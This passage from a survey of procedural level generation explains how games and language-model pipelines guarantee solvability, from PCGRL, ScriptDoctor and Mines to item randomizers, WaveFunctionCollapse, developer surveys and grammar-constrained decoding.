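A generator can also learn without examples. In *PCGRL* (2020), Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues treated level design as a game that a program learns to play by reinforcement learning. The program starts with random tiles, changes a few at a time, and earns a reward when a change brings the level closer to a stated goal. For Sokoban, the goals included equal numbers of boxes and targets and a solution of at least 18 moves. A solver that examined about 5,000 positions checked the solution.

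Khalifa and colleagues trained three kinds of agent, which differed in how much control they had over where to edit, and tested 120 Sokoban levels from each. The percentages of solvable levels were 67.5%, 86.7% and 88.3%, but most of the levels needed fewer than 18 moves. They suggested longer training and a stronger solver, since theirs could solve only simple levels. An agent gets no reward for a hard but solvable level if the solver can't find the solution.

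The trained agent generates levels quickly because it no longer has to search, but again nothing guarantees that a particular level is solvable. Its results depend heavily on the choice of reward, and *PCGRLLM* (2025) proposes having a language model design the reward. According to *PCGRL+* (2024), few people had adopted reinforcement learning for level generation since the approach was introduced.

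Of the three remedies, only repair guarantees anything about an individual level. The other two raise the share of good candidates, so a designer who uses them still needs a checker to test each generated level.

### ScriptDoctor and whole puzzle games

In *ScriptDoctor*, Earle, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) had language models write complete games, both rules and levels, in PuzzleScript, a small programming language for grid puzzles. A model had ten attempts at each game. After a failed attempt, it received its previous code, any compiler errors, and the results of a breadth-first search that examined up to a million positions in each level. The system accepted a game if it compiled and every level had a solution longer than ten moves.

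| Model and prompt | Compiles | At least one level has a solution | Every level has a solution longer than ten moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no example games | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, example games and step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 55% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, example games, from a separate test of prompt lengths | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| o1, example games | 87% | 67% | 7% |
| o3-mini, example games | 93% | 47% | 20% |

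Each row covers at most 20 games, so small differences between rows mean little. The last column is a stricter test than solvability, because a game fails if even one level has a short solution. The second column is a fairer comparison, although it excludes one-move solutions, and its values are still well below the compile rates. Nearly every o3-mini game compiled, but fewer than half had even one solvable level.

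Differences in feedback probably explain part of this gap. A compiler error usually points to a faulty line, but a failed search doesn't show which rule or tile to change. When prompted for longer solutions, the models often just stretched the level by a few rows or scattered some obstacles. Earle and colleagues suggest constraining the model's output with a formal grammar during generation, which could guarantee correct syntax.

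Every accepted game comes with solutions to all its levels, so it is certain to be solvable. But the system discards a lot of work. At o1's rate, it would need about 15 trials, each with up to ten attempts, to get one accepted game. A solution also doesn't prove that the rules work as intended. In one GPT-4o game, the player controls a wizard and a rogue together, and the wizard can teleport through some walls but destroys others. The search used the wall-destroying move to line the two characters up with their targets. Earle and colleagues found that their most complex games tended to be solvable in spite of broken rules, or even because of them.

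Newer models write much larger games. Luo and colleagues cite an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 produced the first version of *Saltline*, a browser-based shooter, from one prompt in about eight hours without human feedback. The report covers only one game, so it doesn't provide a share of solvable games to compare with ScriptDoctor's.

### Agentic PCG and editing with tools

In *Agentic Procedural Content Generation*, Togelius (2026) wrote in March that language models could create levels but weren't particularly good at it. They miscounted players and keys, and they couldn't check for a clear path or playtest the result. Researchers already had programs for counting, path checking and playtesting, so his team gave them to the model as tools.

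*Agentic PCG*, by Jiang, Earle and colleagues, describes the resulting system. The model receives a level as text and measurements such as the length of the solution, then returns a plan and a list of edits. It can place single tiles, lines and rectangles, or call older generators that carve mazes, lay out rooms or connect separate areas. The system applies the edits, scores the new level, and normally keeps the changes only if the score has improved. The loop continues until the model stops or reaches its limit on changes.

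The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, running 20 trials per task to measure quality. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the eight, on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality measures how well the levels meet a fixed set of targets, and control measures how well they meet randomly chosen ones.

| Task | Quality | Diversity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
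| Maze | 0.83–1.00 | 0.10–0.45 | 0.66–1.00 |
| Maze between two doors | 0.85–1.00 | 0.15–0.57 | 0.43–0.82 |
| *Lode Runner* | 0.23–0.26 | 0.03–0.13 | 0.99–1.00 |
| *Super Mario Bros.*, A* player | 0.99–1.00 | 0.85–1.00 | 0.76–0.83 |
| *Super Mario Bros.*, player that always runs and jumps | over 0.99 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.92–0.99 |

Seven of the eight models scored at least 0.99 for quality on the plain maze. The task called for a long path, and all the large models used a zig-zag of walls, which gives the longest one, so their mazes looked much alike. Claude Opus 4.6 had perfect quality and the lowest diversity, while GPT-4o mini had the lowest quality and the highest diversity. Khalifa and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2020 and let their agents change only 20% of the tiles in training, so that the agents would not turn every starting map into the same ideal level.

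The *Lode Runner* levels scored low on quality even though the models met most of the requirements for a working level, including reachable gold, and had nearly perfect control scores. The benchmark also gives a lot of weight to how the solution's path compares with paths from a small collection of human-made levels, which Jiang and colleagues consider a weak measure of whether a level is interesting. Four models scored exactly 0.2292, which suggests that they all ran into the same obstacle. The comparison with human-made levels doesn't explain the low diversity of the *Lode Runner* levels, which were even more alike than the mazes.

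In Mario, the models tended to build flat, low levels and add pits to force the required number of jumps. An A* player with limited computing time can solve such levels easily. Jiang and colleagues call the models capable but unambitious. Some designs were very precise. A model might add a ceiling so that the player couldn't jump over an enemy, or time an enemy's fall so that the player bounced off it. These details depend on how the simulated player moves, so a person might not make the same jumps or kills. Diversity scores stayed high, so the measure evidently doesn't penalise flatness.

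As described, the loop doesn't guarantee solvability. Solvability earns a large bonus in a weighted sum, and optional settings sometimes let the system accept a worse level. The results table doesn't show how many of the final levels were solvable, and the control scores are averages over only the solvable ones. A final pass-or-fail test would provide the guarantee with little extra work, since the system already includes the necessary checker.

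Such a test still wouldn't check whether a level meets requests that the designer makes in ordinary words. One prompt was for an underground cave full of Goombas, the small walking enemies of the Mario games. The model produced an otherwise generic, flat level with a roof too high to affect play. The system keeps or rejects an edit based only on its measurements, none of which covered whether the level was a cave.

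### Four jobs for a large model

Suppose a designer wants levels in which the player needs a key to reach the exit. A large model could write each level, edit levels with tools, write a program that generates them, or write constraints for a solver. The choice determines which part of the process can provide a guarantee, and how levels can satisfy that guarantee but still not be what the designer wanted because the model misunderstood the request.

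| The model's job | Source of a guarantee | How a misunderstanding gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Write the level | A checker that tests every level | The level has a second route to the exit, and the checker tests only whether it is solvable |
| Edit the level with tools | A final pass-or-fail test | The system counts keys and measures the path, but doesn't test whether the player needs the key |
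| Write a generator program | A proof about the program, or a checker for every level it makes | The program always includes a key, and the sample levels pass a test of solvability |
| Write constraints | The solver | The constraint says that the player can reach the key, not that the exit is out of reach without it |

Failures to follow a prompt are easy to measure when the prompt specifies a count. MarioGPT generated the requested number of blocks in 92% of levels, but the requested number of enemies in only 68%. Given a prompt for no enemies, it generated a level with several. A program could have caught that error by counting enemies, but testing whether the player needs the key requires a search with the key removed.

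Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026), in *Procedural Content Metageneration via Program Search and Continual Abstraction Discovery*, had the language model GLM 5.2 write level generators in Python. An evolutionary search tested each program on 30 levels and had the model alter or combine the more successful programs. A run of 50 rounds cost about $25 and took two and a half hours. The resulting program can then make any number of levels without the model.

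A program's validity here is the measured share of its sample levels that are valid. If all 30 sample levels are valid, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% of the program's levels are faulty. Even that is optimistic for a program chosen by search, because the search favours programs that happened to do well on their samples. The measures were also incomplete. For the platform game *Dangerous Dave*, the diversity score compared only the player's routes, so levels that looked alike could count as different.

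A designer can read and correct a Python program, but not a neural network. In half of the experimental conditions, Siper and colleagues also collected useful functions from the best programs for later programs to reuse. The search rediscovered functions that ensure there is exactly one player, find the places a player can reach, and move objects out of unreachable places, each in at least 20 runs. If a function that enforces a property is correct and the program calls it last, every level has that property by construction. The researchers tested the functions but didn't prove them correct.

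In *A Database-Driven Framework for 3D Level Generation with LLMs*, Xu and Verbrugge (2025) used an LLM to write constraints. The model drafted descriptions of objects for a horror game set in a hospital, and rules for where to place them. For example, a key might have to be near a locker and in an earlier room than the exit it opens. People then corrected the model's mistakes, and an optimiser used the rules to assemble multi-floor levels.

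Many of these rules are weighted penalties, not hard constraints. If the key is in a later room than its exit, the penalty grows with the square of the number of rooms between them. The optimiser can still accept that layout if it does well enough on other rules. A separate repair step ensures that the player can get around the level. To guarantee that the key comes first, the designer would have to make that rule a hard constraint.

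A wrong constraint affects every level because the solver follows it exactly. But a reviewer has to find the mistake only once, before any level exists, whereas a model that writes each level separately can make a new mistake each time. Generating a few levels from the draft rules also helps, because a second route to the exit may be easier to notice on a map than in a formula.

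## Evidence from released games and surveys of developers

Most of the generators described so far are research prototypes. Released games use some of the same methods, usually in simpler forms, and their developers often rely on hand-made pieces or the player for part of the guarantee.

### Spelunky's path, ropes and bombs

In Derek Yu's *Spelunky*, the player runs, jumps and climbs down through caves full of traps. Each level is a four-by-four grid of rooms. The generator puts the start in the top row, then extends a path by drawing numbers from 1 to 5. The path goes left on a 1 or 2, right on a 3 or 4, and down on a 5. If it reaches the side of the grid, it drops a row and turns round. When it tries to drop from the bottom row, the generator places the exit there.

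Every room on the path has openings to the left and right. A room where the path drops also has an opening in the floor, and the room below has one in the ceiling. Rooms that are not on the path may be walled off. At the scale of whole rooms, every level therefore has a route to the exit by construction.

The details inside the rooms could still block that route. Kazemi explains in *Spelunky Generator Lessons* that each type of room typically has 8 to 16 hand-made templates, each 10 tiles wide and 8 high. Some tiles are fixed and others vary by chance. Templates also have slots for smaller obstacle blocks. One block has three places where a spike appears a third of the time, and one where a helpful brick appears half the time. This block has 16 variants, and the hardest, with three spikes and no brick, appears about once in 54 times.

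Accounts of the game disagree about whether such details ever block the path. Smith and colleagues write that they can, and that the game makes up for it by giving the player ropes to climb with and bombs to blast through walls. The player can also go back to collect more of both. The Game Maker's Toolkit video *How and Why Spelunky Makes its Own Levels* describes the path as always passable without ropes or bombs. Neither account reports a test, but a program could settle the question by trying every variant of every path room, since every level has a route if each variant connects its openings.

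Even if the path is sound, a player can drop into a pit away from it, and some of those pits would be soft-locks without ropes and bombs. Game Maker's Toolkit quotes Yu as valuing levels "that the player can't easily get stuck in" far above realistic caves. A player can still get stuck after running out of both tools. Such tools also suit only some games. Smith and colleagues ruled them out for their fractions puzzles because they needed tighter control over what counts as a solution.

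The hand-made templates limit variety. *Spelunky's Procedural Space* (2009) counts only about 50 basic room layouts for each of the game's tile sets and estimates that a player could remember them all after 500 playthroughs.

### Mines and the no-guess guarantee

In Minesweeper, the player uncovers squares that don't hide mines. Each uncovered square shows how many of its neighbours are mined. In most versions, the player sometimes has to guess, for example when two mines remain among the last four squares and the numbers don't determine which squares hold them. Simon Tatham's version, Mines, generates boards that never require a guess.

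*Writing a soluble-grid generator for Mines* (Tatham, 2019) describes how the program generates boards that can be solved by deduction. The program waits for the player's first click, because a board that is solvable from one square may not be solvable from another. It then places mines at random and runs a solver that makes the same kinds of deduction as a human player, using only what the player would know at that point. If the solver gets stuck, the program rearranges mines in the still-covered part of the board to make at least one new deduction possible, and the solver continues.

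Moving a mine can invalidate a deduction the solver has already made. So if the program has changed the board, it runs the solver again on the final version from the same first click, and releases the board only if the solver finishes without help. Otherwise it makes more changes, or eventually starts a new board. Tatham's principle is that the code producing candidates can be unreliable as long as the checker is reliable and failures don't take too much time. The solver may reject a board that a cleverer player could work out, but if its deductions are correct, it never accepts a board that requires a guess.

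Plain generate-and-test would have been enough for the usual 16-by-16 board with 40 mines, but the repairs matter much more on crowded boards. In 2005, Simon Tatham investigated why generation failed at high densities and found that the cause was almost always the same. After fixing it, he could apparently generate boards with any number of mines that left at least nine squares free.

Tatham also considered banning arrangements of mines that might force a guess. He expected any such ban to exclude many good boards. It would also give an extra clue to players who knew about it, since they could rule out some positions without looking at the numbers.

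The guarantee applies only to boards that the program delivers, and the program may never deliver one. *Explainable Minesweeper and solvable nonograms* (2025) makes this point about a simpler generator, which draws random boards until a solver succeeds and is not guaranteed to stop. Tatham (2025) traced a hang in Mines to a loop in which the program filled a cleared area with mines, reopened it row by row, and filled it again. Each round solved some squares, so the program counted it as progress and kept running. He changed the program to count only squares that it had never opened before, but was unhappy with the fix and thought the whole strategy for moving mines probably needed rethinking.

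According to the game's manual page, *Mines*, players who prefer riskier boards can turn the guarantee off.

### Item randomizers and assumed fill

An item randomizer shuffles the important items in an existing adventure game, so that experienced players can't rely on remembering where they are. Most randomizers are unofficial fan modifications, although *Bloodstained: Ritual of the Night* includes one and *Axiom Verge* adopted one that began as a fan project. If the shuffle puts a hammer under a rock that only the hammer can break, nobody can finish the game.

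Suppose a small game has four items (a lantern, a hammer, a boat and a gold key) and four chests. The chest in the village is available from the start. The player needs the lantern to enter the cave, the hammer to enter the quarry and the boat to reach the island. The game ends in a castle that requires all four items.

There are 24 ways to put the items in the chests, and only six work, because the chests have to form a chain that starts in the village and ends with the gold key, with each item opening the way to the next. A program that placed the items at random would fail three times out of four.

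Johnson, Trahan and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Algorithms for Randomizing Key Item Locations in Game Worlds*, describe a better method called assumed fill. The program starts by assuming that the player has every item. It takes one away at random, works out where the player could still go, and puts the item in an empty chest there. It then does the same with the next item. The player may also pick up any items already placed within reach. One run might go like this:

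| Item to place | Items the player still has | Empty chests within reach | Chest chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern | Hammer, boat, gold key | Village, quarry, island | Island |
| Hammer | Boat, gold key | Village, cave | Cave |
| Boat | Gold key | Village | Village |
| Gold key | None | Quarry | Quarry |

When the program places the hammer, for example, the player can sail to the island, pick up the lantern there and enter the cave. In the finished game, the player finds the boat in the village, the lantern on the island, the hammer in the cave and the gold key in the quarry.

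Reading the table from the bottom up shows why a completed run always works. Starting with nothing, the player can reach the last item placed. With that item, she can reach the one placed before it, and so on until she has them all. This argument depends on the player keeping each item and on new items never closing off a route. It would fail for the key-and-doors level described earlier, where opening a door uses up the key.

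Assumed fill can still run out of places to put items. If it begins by putting the gold key in the village, the player can't leave without one of the other three items, and the program will have nowhere to put the last of them. It then has to start again. This is common in a game with only four chests, but less common in real games, which have many spare places that can hold coins or ammunition.

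Johnson and colleagues measured how often this happens in five randomly generated worlds, running each method 100,000 times per world. They also tested forward fill, which starts with no items and puts each one somewhere the player can already reach.

| Method | Failed attempts | Average time to get a working result in the fourth world |
|---|---|---|
| Random fill | 85.9–99.9% | 1,357 ms |
| Forward fill | 0% in four worlds, 0.725% in the fifth | 5 ms |
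| Assumed fill | 0% in four worlds, 0.002% in the fifth | 27 ms |

These failures happen during generation, and players never see them if the program checks each result. Random fill needed about 1,800 attempts per success in the fourth world, but that still took less than a second and a half. But the worlds had at most 50 regions, and Johnson and colleagues note that a game such as *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* has hundreds, with much more complicated rules for moving between them. Random fill could take far longer in such a game.

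Some developers accept the extra attempts because the other methods favour certain arrangements. Forward fill tends to put important items early in the game. The developers of DASH, a randomizer for *Super Metroid*, wanted as much randomness as possible. Their program, described in DASH's *Verified Fill*, places a few early items by special rules, scatters the rest at random, and uses a solver to check that the player can finish.

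Bias can also come from a harmless-looking detail of the program. *Dungeon Progression Biases* describes a hypothetical game with one outdoor location and 99 in a dungeon. The program has to place 98 dungeon keys, one important item and one worthless one. It shuffles the list of locations and puts each key in the first free dungeon location, which leaves the outdoor location and the last dungeon location on the list. The outdoor location comes first of these two in 99% of shuffles, so if the important item also takes the first free place, it will be outdoors 99% of the time, rather than the half one might expect.

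A randomizer for *The Legend of Zelda: A Link to the Past* had a more extreme bias. *Correctness of Randomizer Logic* (2019) reports that the randomizer could never put important items in certain valid places. Players could still finish every affected game, so a solvability check would have missed the bug. It was found only after an analysis of 20,000 generated games. The bug mattered because people race each other through these games, sometimes for money, and anyone who knew about it could skip those places. Tatham's worry about banned mine patterns was similar, since in both cases a restriction on what the generator can produce gives information to players who know about it.

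### WaveFunctionCollapse

WaveFunctionCollapse generates a map whose small patterns all come from an example. Paul Merrell published the underlying idea in 2007 as model synthesis, and Maxim Gumin released the version called WaveFunctionCollapse in 2016. Games that use variants of it include *Bad North*, *Townscaper* and *Caves of Qud*.

In a simple version, the program begins by recording which tiles appear next to each other in the example. It then fills in a new map:

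1. Let every cell be any tile.
2. Pick the undecided cell with the fewest remaining options, and choose one of them at random.
3. Remove any option from the neighbouring cells that can't go next to what remains.
4. If a cell loses options, check its neighbours in the same way, and continue until nothing changes.
5. Return to step 2 until every cell has one tile.

Suppose the example is a coastline where sea never touches land directly. If the program chooses sea for one cell, it removes land from the options for the four cells around it, leaving sea or beach. The cells beyond those can still be anything. If it later chooses land two cells away in a straight line, the cell between them has to be beach.

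Step 4 compares only neighbouring cells, so it can miss a conflict that involves many cells. Two parts of the map may grow towards each other until no tile fits between them. A cell with no options left is a contradiction, and the generator usually discards the map and starts again.

Restarting takes a lot of computation on large maps. If a map has 100 blocks and each has an independent 95% chance of avoiding a contradiction, only about 0.6% of attempts will succeed. Merrell's method works on one block at a time, which makes failure much less likely on large, complex maps. If the program could redo each failed block separately, it would need about 105 block attempts on average for the whole map.

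A finished map obeys every adjacency rule, but those rules don't ensure that the player can cross it. For example, a dungeon's rules may require every piece of corridor to connect to another, and four corner pieces can satisfy this by forming a closed ring that nobody can enter. If the example map has wall tiles above other wall tiles, the program may stack them from the top of the new map to the bottom and cut it in half. A route is a property of the whole map, so the designer has to add it as a separate constraint, as Cooper did in Sturgeon, or check for it afterwards.

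This is not a drawback in *Townscaper*. The player builds a town with no goal to reach, so the method only has to produce the local patterns.

### CatSAT in City of Gangsters

Constraint solvers can also keep a game's characters consistent. *City of Gangsters* uses CatSAT, which Horswill describes as a randomized SAT solver. A SAT solver looks for a combination of true and false values that meets every rule, and a randomized one can return different combinations on different runs.

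Horswill gives a small example with three facts about a character, who may be ebullient, depressive or a tanner. One rule forbids being both ebullient and depressive, and another makes all tanners depressive. Three facts give eight combinations, and the solver can return any of the four that obey both rules.

A mistake in these rules would do less harm than one in the rules for a level, because an ebullient tanner would be odd but presumably wouldn't stop anyone from finishing the game.

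### Failure rates that studios don't publish

These games show which guarantees their developers thought were worth the work or computing time. Yu relied on hand-made rooms and tools that let players break the level. Tatham wrote a solver and was still repairing the code around it two decades later. The DASH developers use computing time to guarantee completion without giving up much randomness.

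Released games don't show how often the methods fail, because studios seldom publish failure rates. A game's release shows only that its developers accepted the failures they knew about. Projects whose generators never worked well enough may have been cancelled or switched to hand-made levels, so released games probably make the methods seem more dependable than they are.

Player complaints are not a reliable way to tell whether a generated game can be finished. *Correctness of Randomizer Logic* describes many reports of randomized games that couldn't be finished, almost all of them mistaken. A player who is stuck can't easily tell whether the game is impossible or an item is just well hidden. Players who give up on a level that really is broken may never report it.

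### Surveys of developers

Endrovski, Dormans and Bidarra (2026), in *What game developers actually want from procedural level generation tools*, surveyed 120 people who work on games. Respondents could name up to three concerns about generating levels:

| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Lack of precise artistic control | 48.3% |
| Time to set up, compared with the benefits | 44.2% |
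| Difficulty of debugging unexpected outputs | 41.7% |
| Unpredictable results that affect game balance | 38.3% |
| Technical complexity | 34.2% |

None of the options mentioned levels that can't be finished, so the survey doesn't measure how much developers worry about them. Debugging and unpredictability are the closest options, but a developer could choose either because of levels that can be finished but are ugly or badly balanced. In a separate question about choosing design tools in general, 45% named reliability as a critical factor, behind flexibility (65%), documentation and simplicity.

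The researchers recruited respondents through a mailing list on procedural generation, the Discord communities of related conferences, and their own institutions' LinkedIn networks. These channels mostly reach people who already know the field, so the survey probably overstates how much the industry uses procedural generation and may miss developers who tried it once and gave up.

Even in this group, designers made little use of generated levels. Endrovski and colleagues converted answers about frequency to a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The 30 artists averaged 0.58 and the 34 level and game designers 0.33, and no designer answered "always". The researchers speculate that the main barrier isn't technical, and that tools fail to show designers what new kinds of play they make possible.

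In *Game Design Is Generative Design*, Cook (2025) puts more weight on the difficulty of learning generative design. He reports on surveys of 261 players and 126 game designers, and describes generative design as a skill that is uncommon in the industry and both difficult and intimidating to learn. He proposes teaching it as part of ordinary game design. Both explanations could be true, since a designer who sees little benefit has little reason to learn something hard.

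Endrovski and colleagues also looked at the 20 best-selling roguelikes on Steam, a large online game shop, in February 2026. Roguelikes are descendants of *Rogue*, and generated levels have been a core feature of the genre. Yet none of the 20 generates its full level geometry by algorithm. By the researchers' own labels, six generate a layout of rooms or a branching map, five assemble hand-made pieces, and nine use fixed levels or arenas. (Their summary gives 12 games with some level generation and eight without, but the listed games add up to 11 and nine.)

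The list contains only best-sellers and doesn't record why their developers chose one method over another, so it doesn't show that full generation fails. But hand-made pieces do make properties much easier to guarantee, because a designer can playtest each room and fix it by hand, leaving the program to ensure only that the rooms connect. They also give designers artistic control, the most common concern in the survey.

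### Ten thousand bowls of oatmeal

Most respondents who wrote in their own concern described generated content that lacked meaningful variety. Endrovski and colleagues regretted not including this concern as an option. Kate Compton, who worked on the planet and creature game *Spore*, calls this the problem of 10,000 bowls of oatmeal. A program can easily make 10,000 bowls with the oats arranged differently in each, but the person eating them won't notice or care.

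To keep bad planets out of *Spore*, Compton looked through as many planets as she could and listed the seeds of the good ones for the game to use. According to Game Developer's report on one of her talks, this was faster than writing a proper algorithm. This method is generate-and-test with a person as the checker. Judging planets one by one removes the bad ones, but it doesn't prevent the good ones from all looking alike.

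*Why Oatmeal is Cheap* gives a mathematical reason why variety is hard to get. The complexity of an output here is the length, in bits, of the shortest description from which a computer could reproduce it. For an ideal generator G, the theorem on the slides for *Why Oatmeal is Cheap* is

|G| + P(G) ≥ K*(G) ≥ P(G)

K*(G) is the complexity of the generator's most complex output. |G| is the amount of knowledge in the generator, which we can think of as the length of its program. P(G) is the scale of the possibility space, or the number of bits needed to pick out one output. The left side holds because the program and a seed together describe any output. The right side holds because there aren't enough short descriptions to give every output a different one.

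Suppose a program is 8,000 bits long and takes a 32-bit seed, so it can generate about four billion maps. Each map has 200 by 200 cells and four kinds of tile, so writing one out cell by cell takes 80,000 bits. But the program and seed describe any of these maps in about 8,032 bits, so every map must contain a great deal of repetition or other regularity. Doubling the seed to 64 bits multiplies the number of possible maps by about four billion but raises the limit on the information in each map by only 32 bits. To raise that limit substantially, the developer has to add more to the generator, such as templates or rules.

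Complex output can still be uninteresting. Random noise is extremely complex by this definition, but one screen of it looks much like another. Designers usually want many results that people perceive as distinct, which *Preliminary Poetics of Procedural Generation in Games* calls "multiplicity".

A checker that looks at one level at a time can't guarantee multiplicity, because sameness is a property of a set of levels. The program could compare each new level with earlier ones and reject it if it is too similar. The designer would then need a measure of similarity that matches what players notice, and that measure would have its own specification gap, as the diversity score for *Dangerous Dave* did.

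## Experiments with rules enforced while a language model writes

Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break a formal rule as the model writes, whereas a checker can reject a faulty output only after the model has finished. Developers use constrained decoding mainly when another program has to read the output, because a single missing bracket can make a file unreadable.

### Blocking tokens step by step

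The rule is usually a grammar, which defines every text that counts as valid. Suppose a language model has to say where the key is in the small level with a start room, an exit and a closet. It must answer in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, and the grammar allows only `{"key": "start"}`, `{"key": "exit"}` and `{"key": "closet"}`. The model has written `{"key": "` so far. If each place name is one token, the next step goes like this:

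1. The model gives every token a probability, say 0.5 for "closet", 0.3 for "cellar" and 0.2 for "start".
2. A parser, which keeps track of how the text fits the grammar, marks the tokens that could still lead to a valid text. "Cellar" isn't one of them.
3. The program sets the probability of every unmarked token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.7, so that they add up to 1 again. "Closet" now has 0.71 and "start" has 0.29.
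5. It draws one token at random, appends it and returns to step 1. It allows the marker that ends the output only when the text is complete.

An ordinary checker can't replace the parser. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that such a checker works only on whole texts, so it would reject `{"key": "` as incomplete. The decoder needs a test of whether some ending would make the text valid.

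The method also needs the model's probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that OpenAI's service did not reveal them, so outsiders couldn't use the method there. AI companies now run it themselves. Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs* promises responses that always fit the developer's schema, which describes the fields a JSON text must have and what each may contain. However, the feature supports only part of the schema language.

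### What the guarantee covers

If the parser is correct, every completed output is valid. The empty text can be extended to a valid output, each new token keeps this possible, and the model can stop only when the text is complete.

But the model may never finish writing. In one of Mündler and colleagues' tests, the decoder blocked CodeLlama 34B from using a function that didn't exist. The model chose a permitted one instead, then kept adding function calls to the same line and never finished the program. A time or length limit would stop the model, but the output would still be broken.

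The guarantee also covers only form. If the key is in the start room, `{"key": "closet"}` is wrong but still valid JSON. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this case "wrong answer, valid schema", and *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) argues for testing whether the values are right as well as whether they fit the schema. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) warns that the technique could help someone generate well-formed but malicious database queries.

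### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking (setting probabilities to zero) also changes which valid texts the model tends to write. Suppose the grammar allows a text to begin with 0 or 1. The model strongly prefers 0, but if it wrote freely from there, it would almost never produce a valid text.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Share of outputs with masking | Share if we keep only valid texts |
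|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 90.9% |

The last column describes generate-and-test. Of all the texts the model writes freely, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% are valid and begin with 0, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% are valid and begin with 1. The share of valid texts that begin with 0 is 0.9/9.9, or 9.1%. With masking, 90% of outputs begin with 0, because both first tokens can lead to a valid text and masking doesn't change their probabilities. After a 0, masking then forces a valid ending, which the model would have written only 1% of the time.

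To match generate-and-test, the decoder would have to weight each token t like this:

corrected weight of t = p(t) × v(t)

where p(t) is the model's probability for the token and v(t) is the chance that the model, writing freely after it, would produce a valid text. Masking replaces v(t) with 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, show that masking is exact only if v(t) is the same for every allowed token.

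In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with the language model Mixtral. They prompted it to write a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it did so about 90% of the time. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string beginning with 1. Only 30% of the strings then ended in 1, because whenever the model began with 0, the mask forced it to write 00000. The grammar didn't include the requirement to end in 1, so that requirement was part of the specification gap, and masking made the model meet it less often.

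The size of the distortion depends on the format. Nie and colleagues measured it as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is 0.81 for the first token in the table above. For Qwen3-8B, it was between 0.17 and 0.68 on JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts. On strings of balanced brackets, it reached 0.996.

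### Correcting the distortion

Generate-and-test causes no distortion, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that there is no limit to how many attempts it may need. It would need about ten in the example with 0 and 1. On the brackets, Qwen3-8B produced a valid string about once in ten million attempts.

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking. After each output, it records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimate of v(t) for the tokens that led to those removals. After it has written 00000 once, its estimate for beginning with 0 drops from 1 to less than one in a hundred million, so it will almost certainly begin the next string with 1. Park and colleagues proved that the estimates eventually become exact.

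In practice this can take a long time. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, most of which involved writing short programs. On one problem, ASAp found a correct program 1,588 times and masking only 12 times, but on another, which asked for a program that turns names into initials, ASAp was right 69 times and masking 363 times. On some problems the distribution had barely improved after all 2,000 samples, which is a lot of computation for a user who wants one answer.

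Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, write several texts at once and move effort towards the promising ones. Their program repeats three steps:

1. Extend each unfinished text by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply the text's weight by the share of probability that the mask left standing. If the mask had to remove 99% of it, the weight falls to a hundredth.
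3. When a few texts hold most of the weight, draw a new set at random according to weight. Heavy texts get copied and light ones tend to disappear.

With ten texts in the example above, about nine would begin with 0 and one with 1. If their weights fell to exactly 0.01 and 0.9, the nine would total 0.09 and the other 0.9, which gives the right proportions. But there is a 35% chance that none of the ten begins with 1, which leaves no such text to copy. Over many runs, the method would pick 0 about 39% of the time, which is much better than 90% but still far from the correct 9.1%, though using more texts would bring it closer.

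The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as running the finished lines of a program on a test case. Loula and colleagues tried the method on data-science code, database queries, goal descriptions for a planning program, and molecules. In three of the four areas, it let small models outperform models more than eight times as large. The extra checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. Writing ten texts also takes more computation than writing one.

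Most of the improvement came from the extra checks and from copying promising texts. Correcting the distortion alone gave a modest gain, which suggests that the distortion is a smaller problem for realistic code than for strings of brackets. A developer with spare computing time would probably gain more from adding a check than from making the probabilities more accurate.

Nie and colleagues proved that calculating v(t) can be as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem in NP, so an exact correction is impractical for grammars in general. It is feasible for small formats, and it removed 97% of the distortion on the brackets. Looking one token ahead removed 14% with almost no slowdown, but increased the distortion on some JSON formats.

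### Schemas that the software only partly enforces

The guarantee depends on the engine, the software that translates the developer's schema into a mask. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested six engines on nearly 10,000 schemas, most from real software. They recorded how many schemas each engine accepted and how many of those it produced valid output for.

| Engine | Function-call schemas: accepted | Valid, of those accepted | Hard GitHub schemas: accepted | Valid, of those accepted |
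|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model only) | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| Llama.cpp | 98% | 97% | 61% | 63% |
| Outlines | 99% | 96% | 47% | 6% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

The sixth engine, Google's Gemini, accepted less than 1% of the hard schemas. The results in the first five rows came from one small Llama model, so OpenAI's figures aren't directly comparable with them. Some failures were timeouts, which explain much of Outlines' poor result. Developers have had almost two years to improve these engines since the test.

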